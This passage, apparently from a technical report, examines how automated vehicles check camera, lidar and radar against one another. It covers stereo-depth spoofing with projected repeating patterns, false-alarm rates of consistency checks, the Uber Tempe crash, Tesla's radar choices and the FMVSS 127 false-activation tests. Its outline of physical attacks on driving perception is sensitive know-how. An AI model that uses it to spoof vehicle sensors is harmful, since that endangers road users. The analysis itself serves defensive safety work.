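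Attackers can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. *DoubleStar* (2021) created false nearby obstacles by shining two lights that the software mistook for one object. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) needed only a simple repeating pattern. Stereo software finds distance by matching a patch in one image to the same patch in the other, and it may choose the wrong patch when several in the pattern look alike. With the camera pair from the earlier disparity example, a 5-pixel matching error makes a car 30 metres away appear to be about 49 or 22 metres away, depending on the direction of the error.

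Bhupathiraju and colleagues made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2. They also tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that fuses stereo with lidar. In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. They tested the attack at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour only in a simulator, where it was feasible. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and a small pattern can be enough.

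A pattern on a real car can make stereo contradict a lidar that is working correctly, which weakens the case for using stereo as the trusted reference. An attacker who added false lidar points at the same wrong distance could make the two sensors agree again, and the single-camera image would still fit both. Objects with repeating patterns, such as fences, can cause the same stereo error without an attacker. Existing defences did not stop the attack, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores of competing matches to detect and suppress wrong depths.

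### Two kinds of sensor at once

The lidar road tests, *PhantomLiDAR* and the stereo study each attacked only one kind of sensor. Sato and colleagues list physical tests from earlier work, but only of lidar spoofing, so the list does not show whether anyone has spoofed two kinds of sensor together on a moving car. They think several copies of their equipment could attack several lidars at once, but this would not affect a camera.

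Zhu and colleagues used foil-covered cardboard to hide a real car from camera, lidar and radar without injecting any signals. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers in Munich place tape over a lidar or a camera. This requires touching the vehicle, and Laskov does not report a test in which both sensors were taped and their errors agreed.

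## How often honest sensors disagree

A vehicle would run a consistency check on every scan, and hardly any scans would contain an attack. The others can still contain benign disagreement, meaning a conflict between sensors that no attacker caused. If this happened too often, no one could act on the alarm.

### Timing, alignment and viewpoint

Two sensors rarely measure an object at the same instant. If a camera image and a lidar scan are taken 50 milliseconds apart, an oncoming car closing at 30 metres per second gets 1.5 metres closer between them. A gap of that size between a lidar range and a radar range would use up the whole tolerance in the earlier example, where the check raised an alarm beyond three standard errors. It has little effect on a check of box overlap, because the car moves along the line of sight. When the car is 30 metres away, the two boxes still overlap by about 0.9.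 Cross traffic affects an overlap check more, since a car passing through a junction at 15 metres per second moves 75 centimetres sideways in the same time.

A spinning lidar adds to the problem because it takes a tenth of a second to complete a turn, so one timestamp covers points from different moments. *CATS-V2V* (2025), which presents a dataset of real traffic scenes chosen for their difficulty, first paired images and scans by timestamp. The average overlap between camera and lidar was 0.37, and the centres of the objects lay 61.5 pixels apart. Only 39% of objects reached an overlap of 0.5, so a check with that threshold would have found no match for the other 61%. Matching each object's points to the image closest in time and correcting for motion raised the average overlap to 0.46, but 41% of objects still fell short of 0.5. The figures should be better in ordinary traffic.

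Calibration, the record of how the sensors sit relative to one another, also drifts. *MambaFusion* (2026) blames heat, vibration and stress on the mountings, and cites studies that found drifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed systems. An error of 0.5 degrees displaces an object 50 metres away by 0.44 metres. In an image with a focal length of 720 pixels, that is a shift of about 6 pixels at any distance, and the consequences depend on how large the object appears. The table gives the overlap that remains when the two boxes have the same size and only a sideways shift separates them:

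| Object | Distance | Overlap after 0.5° | Overlap after 2° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 10 m | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Car, 1.8 m wide | 50 m | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 10 m | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide | 50 m | 0.07 | none |

A bent mounting, unlike a timing error, affects every frame until somebody recalibrates the sensors. Comparing camera and lidar can't show which of them has moved, although the effect on the vehicle differs. *FlowCalib* (2026) compares a lidar turned 3 degrees out of alignment with a camera turned 3 degrees the other way. The relative error is the same, but the misaligned lidar degrades object detection more.

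Even perfectly aligned sensors have different views because they are mounted in different places. Suppose a vehicle has a lidar on its roof, 2 metres above the road, and a camera behind its windscreen at 1.4 metres. A child 1.2 metres tall stands 20 metres ahead, behind a parked car that is 10 metres away and 1.5 metres high. The lidar's beams clear the parked car and hit the top 20 centimetres of the child. From the camera's position, the parked car hides everything below 1.6 metres at the child's distance, so the lidar detects a child that the camera cannot.

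A designer can widen the tolerance to absorb these errors, but the check then misses errors that matter. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, describe a monitor that compares reported objects with a grid of lidar points. The smallest position error it is certain to detect is

$$dx_{\min} = \sqrt{2}\,(c_{\text{grid}} + \delta_{\text{safe}}) + \gamma\,\Delta B,$$

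where $c_{\text{grid}}$ is the width of a grid cell, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ the margin for noise, $\Delta B$ the uncertainty about the object's edge and $\gamma$ a setting for sensitivity. They treat 1 metre as the error that starts to matter, because it can put a pedestrian on the road instead of beside it. With invented values of 20 centimetres for both the cell and the margin, the first term is 0.57 metres. If the designer raises the margin to 1.5 metres to cover the 50-millisecond gap in oncoming traffic, it becomes 2.4 metres. Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor in the Carla simulator, with object positions taken directly from the simulator, so their results say little about how often real detectors would set it off.

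### Weather, light and damaged sensors

Some materials look different to a laser and a camera. Clean glass lets most of the laser light through and reflects the rest like a mirror, so a lidar may detect furniture behind a shop window or show a second copy of a passing car in the wrong place. Fog, tyre spray from lorries and exhaust all scatter the pulses. On a cold morning, the exhaust plume behind a car at a red light can return a cluster of points where the camera shows a faint haze. Road signs have coatings that send light straight back to its source, and the echo can be strong enough to overload the lidar's receiver and add false points around the sign. A low sun washes out objects in the camera image that the lidar still detects.

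Researchers have studied such conditions mainly by corrupting recorded data. *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023) simulates misalignment by rotating one sensor up to 2 degrees about each axis, and delay by replacing one sensor's data with older data. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), a fusion network called TransFusion lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average under spatial misalignment. When one sensor's frames froze, the accuracy of every method fell in proportion to the share of frozen frames, which ranged from 10 to 90%. These figures measure the accuracy of fusion, not false alarm rates. Even if a fusion network tolerates a misaligned camera, a check that compares that camera with the lidar can still raise a false alarm.

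The clearest evidence of that gap comes from a study of a complete driving system. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and injected them into Baidu's Apollo. They ran each of 100 scenarios with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the vehicle drove safely without it. Violations included collisions, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to arrive. These are some of the results, averaged over ten rounds:

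| Fault | Example of a cause | Violations with camera fault | Violations with lidar fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed direction of the sensor | Bumpy road | 0.6 | 95 |
| Changed position of the sensor | Bumpy road | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | Another car's high beams | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Mist on the lens | Humid air | 0.2 | not tested separately |
| Snow on the lens | Snowfall | 22.6 | not tested separately |
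| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | Bad weather | does not apply | 85.8 |
| Signals from other lidars | Nearby automated vehicles | does not apply | 78.6 |

Apollo handled a displaced camera in almost every scenario. A check that projects lidar boxes into that camera's image could still flag the fault in every frame, even though it hardly affects the vehicle's driving. By contrast, an alarm about a displaced lidar would be justified even though nobody attacked the vehicle. Strong light is the worst case for comparing the sensors, because it degrades both camera and lidar and leaves neither as a reference.

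The counts show how much harm a fault can do, not how often it happens, because a search program adjusted the settings of each fault to find the most damaging version. Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They selected only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation, and succeeded in 60% of those with a partly covered camera lens, 82% with a turned lidar and 92% with strong light.

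Detectors make mistakes even in good weather with healthy sensors. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each find 95% of objects, and their misses are independent, then 9.5% of objects are found by only one of them. With five objects in view and ten scans a second, that is an average of almost five mismatches per second.

### From flags to alarms per hour

Shadow-Catcher's false alarm rate of 0.069 per object sounds low until it is converted into driving terms. The KITTI scenes that Hau and colleagues checked by hand contained about five objects each, so a lidar that turns ten times a second gives the check 50 objects to judge every second:

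$$0.069 \times 5 \times 10 \approx 3.5 \text{ flags per second},$$

or about 12,400 an hour. Nobody could respond to each of them.

The usual remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flags in a row on the same object. If the errors were independent from scan to scan, the chance of five consecutive flags would be $0.069^5$, about 1.6 in a million. At 180,000 object checks an hour, that would give about one false alarm every three and a half hours.

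The errors are correlated over time, because the taller objects that cause most of these false alarms are still there a tenth of a second later. In a queue of traffic, the vehicles and objects can stay in the same positions for minutes.

Flags that persist from scan to scan can greatly increase the number of false alarms. A simple model keeps the overall rate at 0.069 but gives an object flagged in one scan a 90% chance of being flagged in the next, so that a run of flags lasts one second on average. New runs then begin at a rate of $0.069 \times 0.1$, or 0.0069 per object and scan, and $0.9^4$, about 66%, of them reach a fifth flag. This produces about 800 separate alarms an hour instead of 0.3. Getting back to 0.3 would require about 80 flags in a row. That takes eight seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour covers 110 metres. The 90% figure is invented, but a real value could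 be measured from any continuous recording.

*The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that a perception component is safe, makes the same point in general terms. A component produces errors frame by frame, but danger arises from sequences of errors, so the developer needs an explicit expression that links the two. That expression changes with conditions, since rain can cause a series of position errors and lead to a wrong estimate of an oncoming car's speed. Sequences also mattered in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), where a simulated vehicle followed another that its perception sometimes failed to detect. Detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

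Waiting for more flags also delays the response to a real problem. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), when the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, braking started 0.6 seconds late on average and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Five scans take half a second, so a check that waits for five flags could confirm a hiding attack only after the 0.4-second threshold had passed.

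Shadow-Catcher's second stage should remove some of the first stage's false alarms. Hau and colleagues measured its accuracy on shadows of all kinds, but the first stage's false alarms come from shadows with stray points in them, and the second stage probably makes more mistakes on those.

### Rare attacks make most alarms false

The earlier example with ADoPT showed that precision is low when attacks are rare, and Bayes' rule gives the general relation. Let $\pi$ be the share of checked objects that are ghosts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The precision is then

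$$P(\text{ghost} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With Shadow-Catcher's rates, $d = 0.94$ and $f = 0.069$, precision depends almost entirely on $\pi$:

| Ghosts among the checked objects | Flags that point to a ghost |
|---|---|
| One in two | 93% |
| 543 in 2,745, the mixture Hau and colleagues used for the second stage | 77% |
| One in 1,000 | 1.3% |
| One in 9 million | one in 660,000 |

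The last row assumes one two-second attack in 1,000 hours of driving, an invented rate that is probably higher than the real one. Precision depends on how common attacks are, so a researcher who builds a test set with a ghost in every scene has in effect chosen the precision. The detection rate and false alarm rate carry over to the road if the scenes are similar, but precision and scores computed from it, such as F1, do not.

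If there is one attack per 1,000 hours, at least half of the alarms are genuine only if the check raises no more than one false alarm in that time. Requiring five flags in a row would still produce about 280 false alarms for each attack if errors are independent, and about 800,000 in the model with lasting errors.

Any alarm can still be useful if the reaction to it is harmless, and many alarms point to real faults that a vehicle should detect. But an alarm that is nearly always false can't justify hard braking on its own.

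### Which checks report their false alarms

Published rates use different units. The last column converts them to one hour of continuous driving at ten scans a second:

| Check | False alarms reported | Data | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-Catcher | 6.9% of objects | KITTI, with boxes from its labels | about 12,400 |
| CARLO, as Cho and colleagues rebuilt it | 47.2% of frames | nuScenes | about 17,000 |
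| ADoPT | under 10% of frames | nuScenes | up to 3,600 |
| AION | under 1% of windows, by choice of threshold | KITTI and nuScenes | up to 360 |
| PercepGuard | 5% of tracks | BDD100K driving videos | 25, if the vehicle meets 500 objects an hour |
| 3D-TC2 | no separate rate | nuScenes | unknown |
| PhyScout | none of the normal signs in a small indoor trial | robot and simulator | unknown |
| PhySense | not part of its headline result | nuScenes, KITTI, simulator and real drives | unknown |

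The conversions count every flag as an alarm, whereas a real system would filter the flags. They still allow a rough comparison, in which AION and PercepGuard look best, although both detect something other than lidar ghosts. PercepGuard's advantage comes partly from the fact that it checks each track once instead of checking every frame.

None of these figures is a count of alarms over many hours of ordinary driving. The rates depend on the scenes in KITTI and nuScenes, so they could be too low for a winter night and too high for an empty motorway. Shadow-Catcher's rate would probably also be higher with boxes from a detector, which are less accurate. A convincing test would run the complete check on continuous logs and report the number of alarms per hour and how long each one lasted.

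### The cost of suppressing alarms

How many false alarms a vehicle can afford depends on what it does about them. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the collision rate $\lambda$ from two kinds of error, false alarms and missed objects:

$$\lambda = \sum_{t \in \{1,2\}} \lambda_{p_t}\, p_{S_t},$$

where $\lambda_{p_t}$ is the rate of errors of kind $t$ and $p_{S_t}$ the probability that the traffic at that moment turns such an error into a collision. Human drivers have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours, and Oboril and colleagues want automated vehicles to go 1 to 10 million hours between collisions.

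A false alarm does harm when the vehicle brakes and the driver behind can't stop in time. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, Oboril and colleagues found that a false alarm has noticeable consequences only if it causes emergency braking for more than a second. At 130 kilometres per hour, a one-second false alarm leads to a severe collision only if the following car is less than 20 metres behind. They therefore left false alarms out of their calculation, but false alarms could matter for a check that raises many of them. If a car is following that closely one moment in a thousand (an invented figure), 0.3 alarms an hour with hard braking would cause a collision about every 3,600 hours, nearly 300 times more often than the lower target allows.

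These numbers explain the temptation to make a vehicle hesitate before it brakes. The developers of one test vehicle gave in to it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, described the result in its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. There was no attack, and the system reported no sensor failure. The sensors detected her early, but the software kept changing its mind about what she was:

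| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, from lidar | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object, from lidar | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, from lidar | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
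| 1.2 | Bicycle, from lidar | In the Volvo's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never identified that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43 miles per hour, but took no action for the next second. Uber called this period "action suppression" and told investigators it was introduced because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not alert her. She had been looking down while her phone streamed a television programme. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

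The one-second suppression of braking was only part of the cause. Most of the lost time came earlier, in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's record, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Stopping in that distance required a constant deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. The software also had a rule against braking at full strength just to reduce the speed of an unavoidable crash, so if Uber had removed the suppression alone, the car would still only have slowed gently. If Uber had removed both the suppression and this rule, and had used the higher limit it later adopted on how quickly braking builds up, the impact would have been at about 23 miles per hour by the same rough calculation.

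According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber abolished action suppression, allowed emergency braking to soften a crash, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the new software, it identified the pedestrian about 88 metres away and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber also said that the changes had caused no increase in hard braking for false emergencies in testing at up to 25 miles per hour, which resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Uber's statement suggests that better use of an object's history can partly replace a delay, but it gives no false alarm rate for 45 miles per hour, the speed at which the car in Tempe had been allowed to drive.

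## What production driver assistance does when radar and camera differ

Uber's test car delayed braking for one second so that a person could confirm the hazard. A production car can check a second sensor instead. Many production cars combine a forward-facing radar with a camera behind the windscreen, and their software needs a rule for when only one of them detects an obstacle. The software can require both sensors to detect it before braking, or brake when either one does.

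### Both or either

Suppose the camera misses 1% of real obstacles and the radar misses 2%. Each also mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for an obstacle, and their errors are independent. (The figures are invented.) If both must agree, the car misses an obstacle whenever at least one sensor does:

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.98 = 0.0298$$

If the system accepts a detection from either radar or camera, it misses an obstacle only when both sensors miss it, which happens with probability $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. This rule produces more false reports than requiring both sensors to agree, because a false detection from either one is enough.

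| Rule | Real obstacles missed | Harmless objects that cause braking |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Radar alone | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both must agree | 2.98% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Either is enough | 0.02% | about 1 in 500 |

A car passes far more harmless objects than real threats. If it passes 100,000 harmless objects for every obstacle it is about to hit, the either-one rule causes 200 false brakings for each genuine one. The both-agree rule causes about one false braking for every ten genuine ones, but fails to brake for one obstacle in 34. In a car with driver assistance, the driver is supposed to deal with obstacles the system misses, but cannot prevent a false braking. Designers therefore have a strong reason to require the radar and camera to agree.

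The independence assumption makes the calculated miss rate for the either-one rule too low. If one obstacle in 200 is of a kind that neither sensor was designed to detect, the rule misses at least 0.5% of obstacles, 25 times the calculated figure. The both-agree rule does poorly on objects that one sensor detects badly. Radar is worse than a camera at detecting people and has serious trouble with wood and plastic, as Fortune (2016) reported, so a car that always requires radar confirmation will miss more of these.

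An attacker who controls one sensor can hide a real car if the system requires both sensors to agree, or add a ghost car if it accepts a report from either one. With the figures above, the both-agree rule accepts a radar ghost only one time in 1,000, when the camera also happens to make a false report, and the either-one rule still detects 98% of the cars hidden from the camera. Neither rule raises an alarm when the sensors disagree.

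### Why radars discount stationary objects

A radar on a car travelling at 30 metres per second measures a closing speed of 30 metres per second to a stopped car ahead, and almost the same speed to every sign, bridge and drain cover. If a sign is 100 metres ahead and 5 metres higher than the radar, the line to it rises by 2.9 degrees, so its radial speed is $30 \cos 2.9° \approx 29.96$ metres per second. The difference of 4 centimetres per second is too small to distinguish the sign from a stopped car, and older radars do not measure height.

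A strong radar echo can come from a small object. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company post about its driver-assistance software, explains that a dish-shaped metal surface amplifies the reflected signal, so a discarded drinks can with its concave end towards the car may look like a large obstacle. A moving car ahead is much easier to pick out because hardly anything else on the road has its speed. Designers can therefore reduce false alarms by giving little weight to stationary objects, but the system will then sometimes ignore a stopped car.

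Crossing traffic falls into the same group. A lorry crossing the road at right angles has almost no speed of its own towards or away from the approaching car, so the radar measures nearly the same Doppler speed for it as for a stationary object such as a bridge.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on a highway near Williston, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on and the cruise speed set to 74 miles per hour. A lorry turned across its path. The car drove under the semitrailer without braking, and its driver died.

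The *ODI Resume* (2017), from the Office of Defects Investigation at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the car's automatic emergency braking needed agreement from radar and camera before it would brake. The camera used a Mobileye chip that classified vehicles from a large collection of images of their rear ends, and the side of a semitrailer was not among its targets. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. Each sensor's design could therefore lead it to disregard the lorry, and one sensor doing so was enough to prevent braking.

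The car's records don't show which sensor failed. The NTSB found no sign in them that the system had identified the lorry, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The images on the car's memory card came from an unrelated event before the crash. Tesla officials told US Senate committee staff that the company's engineers had two main theories, according to a press report quoted in flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic*. Either the camera and the radar both missed the lorry, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps as coming from an overpass or a sign. If both sensors missed it, neither voting rule would have helped. If the computer dismissed a correct radar signal, accepting either sensor might have saved the driver, but only with a radar that didn't also make the car brake for every overpass.

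NHTSA estimated that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry for at least seven seconds. At 74 miles per hour, the car covers about 230 metres in that time, and it can stop in about 80 metres at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The car had ample room to brake, but its software had no detection that it would act on.

Like Tesla, the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA contacted had not designed their braking systems, up to model year 2016, to respond to crossing vehicles. An earlier research project on automatic braking had concluded that such crashes were hard to predict, and that it was hard to balance braking for them against more false activations. NHTSA found no defect and closed the investigation in January 2017. Its report also says that the software in Tesla's car and comparable ones was designed to avoid false braking.

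### Letting the radar brake alone

In September 2016, four months after the crash, Tesla announced in a post that the radar, until then a supplement to the camera, could become a primary sensor and brake the car without the camera's confirmation. Chief executive Elon Musk told reporters that the company had not been confident it could resolve the radar's false positives, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0*. He also said Tesla believed the update would have saved the Williston driver.

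Tesla described three steps for reducing false alarms. First, the software would take in six times as many radar objects as before. Second, it would compare radar snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart, along with the car's speed and expected path, to separate real objects from stray reflections. The third step was for the hardest cases, overhead signs on a rise and bridges over a dip, which look like obstacles until it is too late to brake. Tesla's cars would first record the positions of stationary radar objects without reacting to them, and compare the moments when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a whitelist of locations to ignore.

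The car would begin to brake mildly on radar alone only after the data showed that false braking would be rare. It would brake at full force once the estimated probability of a collision reached about 99.99%. If that estimate is accurate, about one full-force braking in 10,000 is a mistake. Under the rule in the example above, which requires both sensors to agree, about one in 11 is a mistake, so a single report from each sensor would not justify that much confidence.

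A drawback of the whitelist is that a lorry that breaks down under a listed bridge may return an echo from nearly the same place as the bridge, and a radar without height measurement may not be able to separate them. The silent comparison with drivers is a way to measure how often an alarm would go off in ordinary driving, a question the published consistency checks leave open. Tesla's post describes the method but gives no counts.

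On 1 March 2019, a Tesla again drove under a semitrailer that was crossing its path, this time in Delray Beach, Florida. Investigators used the car's video to estimate the lorry's speed at 11 miles per hour (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, 2020). One crash cannot show how often the newer software prevented others, but it is evidence against taking Musk's statement to mean that the problem of crossing lorries had been solved in general.

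### Tesla drops the radar

In April 2021 Musk asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision is much more precise, so it is better to concentrate on vision than to fuse the sensors (CleanTechnica, *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision*, 2021). The following month, Electrek reported that Tesla had begun delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America.

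Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI work, defended the company's move to vision-only software in a talk. He said the vision system was a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise" (quoted in TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar*, 2021). He showed a bridge abutment and a parked lorry that confused the older software with radar but that the vision-only software handled correctly. A blog post by the chip-design company Cadence points out that he was unlikely to show an example where the older software did better.

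The right answer to Musk's question depends on what the sensors are measuring. A camera is better at telling whether an object is a car or a bridge, and which lane it is in, but radar is better at measuring distance. If a single camera estimates a distance of 30 metres with a standard error of 3 metres (an invented but plausible figure) and a radar measures it with an error of 0.5 metres, the textbook weighting from the first section gives the radar 97% of the weight. Tesla claimed that its network had learned to judge distance and speed well enough from video. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought this justification made sense. It also reports that Tesla had trained the network that replaced the radar on video augmented with radar data and human labelling.

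A car without radar has no radar-camera disagreement to resolve, but its camera still makes mistakes, and it lacks an independent measurement that could contradict, for example, a phantom projected onto the road. Radar adds nothing if the car always follows its camera, but it helps if the car can determine when each sensor is reliable, especially in fog or glare.

After Tesla removed radar, Consumer Reports withdrew its top recommendation for the affected cars, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to do the same, and NHTSA stopped listing four safety features for them (Krisher, 2021). These organisations were responding to missing or untested functions, not to measurements of the new system's accuracy. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, several engineers had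 warned Musk against the removal, and two years later Tesla was installing a new version of the sensor. In 2025 Musk still argued that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", as quoted by Electrek (2025).

### Separate systems

For more automated vehicles, Mobileye, whose chip processed the camera images in the Williston car, instead builds two independent perception systems. One uses only cameras and the other uses radar and lidar, so each can be judged without the other.

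Using two separate perception systems could greatly reduce the test driving a developer needs, provided their failures are independent. Suppose each system misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, and the vehicle brakes when either system reports an obstacle. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. A developer could then test each system over some tens of thousands of hours instead of driving hundreds of millions with the combination. But if one in 100 of the camera system's failures coincides with a failure of the other system, for instance because low sun blinds both the camera and the lidar, the joint rate rises to one in a million hours. A developer cannot detect that overlap by testing each system alone.

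False alarms add up in such a design. If each system brakes unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle does so about once in 500, unless further logic decides which system to believe. Designing that logic raises Musk's question again, and companies rarely publish how it works.

The two separate object lists would also suit a consistency check. An attacker would have to defeat both systems to hide a real car from a vehicle that accepts a report from either one.

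### Complaints about phantom braking

Phantom braking means braking for an obstacle that does not exist or poses no danger. Owners of the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y began to complain about it more often in November 2021, about half a year after Tesla removed the radar. NHTSA had received 354 complaints when it opened an investigation into an estimated 416,000 cars on 16 February 2022 (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). By 4 May, when it wrote to Tesla for information, it had received 758 (NHTSA, 2022).

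The investigation closed on 29 June 2026 without a recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 695,000 cars, 1,182 reports from owners to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla's records, or 25,900 reports without duplicates. Complaints typically described a car travelling at highway speed with cruise control on and nothing ahead in the lane, which then lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

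Those figures correspond to decelerations of about 1.5 to 9 metres per second squared, from firm slowing to an emergency stop. The absence of crashes is consistent with Oboril and colleagues' analysis of German motorway traffic, in which a false alarm mattered only if it caused more than a second of emergency braking with another car close behind.

NHTSA writes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to vision alone in mid-2021. This is weak evidence that dropping the radar caused the braking problem, because Tesla introduced new software at the same time. Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the braking, and reports to the agency fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla may therefore have largely fixed the fault without restoring the radar, although the decline could also mean that owners had stopped complaining.

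Publicity affected the number of complaints. More arrived in the 11 weeks after NHTSA opened the investigation than in all the time before it, even though Tesla issued its updates during those weeks. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

The counts also do not give a rate. If each of the 695,000 cars used cruise control for 100 hours a year over four years (an invented figure), the 25,900 reports would amount to about one per 10,700 hours. If only one event in 100 led to a report, there would be an event about every 107 hours. Complaints also capture only one kind of error, because a driver notices when the car brakes for nothing but seldom notices that it failed to detect a car for which the driver was already braking. A comparison of cars with and without radar based on complaints would therefore favour whichever system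 failed to detect more objects.

Other vehicles have had similar trouble:

| Vehicles or subject | Owner complaints or reports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 1,182 | closed June 2026, no recall |
| "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking", opened September 2023 | 69 | closed December 2024 |
| Certain Freightliner lorries, opened May 2023 | 18 | still open in November 2026 |

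The figure of 69 comes from NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024). Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truckers, also covers the Freightliner case and adds that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. It also mentions a recent recall of automatic emergency brakes by the manufacturer Paccar. Truck drivers told regulators about false braking set off by an overpass's shadow and by guardrails on a curve. Radar braking has difficulty with stationary metal objects straight ahead, such as a guardrail on a curve. A shadow has no effect on radar, which suggests that the camera was responsible in that case.

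Readers cannot use the table to rank the vehicles, because they differ in their systems and in how many are on the road. The Tesla complaints also concern cruise control, which NHTSA treats as separate from automatic emergency braking. An attack would be hard to find in such records, because a driver whose car braked for a projected image would probably file the same complaint as one whose car braked for a shadow. Nothing in NHTSA's account suggests an attack, but NHTSA was looking for a defect.

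### False-activation tests in the US braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which sets performance requirements for automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains that the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The car must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and up to 45 for a pedestrian.

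At 62 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. The software therefore has to start braking for a stationary car two seconds before it would hit it. At that distance, an older radar's 4-degree resolution spans 3.8 metres, which is wider than a lane. A designer can meet the requirement by trusting one sensor sooner, but that causes extra false braking, which only better sensors or software can avoid.

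*FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, outlines the rule's two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives towards a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles outside its path. Both scenarios can mislead radar. The plate is metal and stationary but harmless, and a radar with poor angular resolution may place the two vehicles in the car's lane. Requiring the camera's agreement should help in both cases. Neither test includes the shadows described in the complaints, so a car that brakes for shadows could still pass.

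A few clean runs also cannot rule out a rare fault. If a car crosses the plate 100 times without braking, the true rate of false braking could still be as high as 3% per crossing, at 95% confidence. The requirement to avoid vehicles covers only a lead vehicle that faces the same way in the same lane, so a car that cannot detect a lorry crossing its path, as in Williston, could comply.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and to September 2032 for small ones. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems struggle at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). The proposal is not final, although some headlines described the deadline as already extended.

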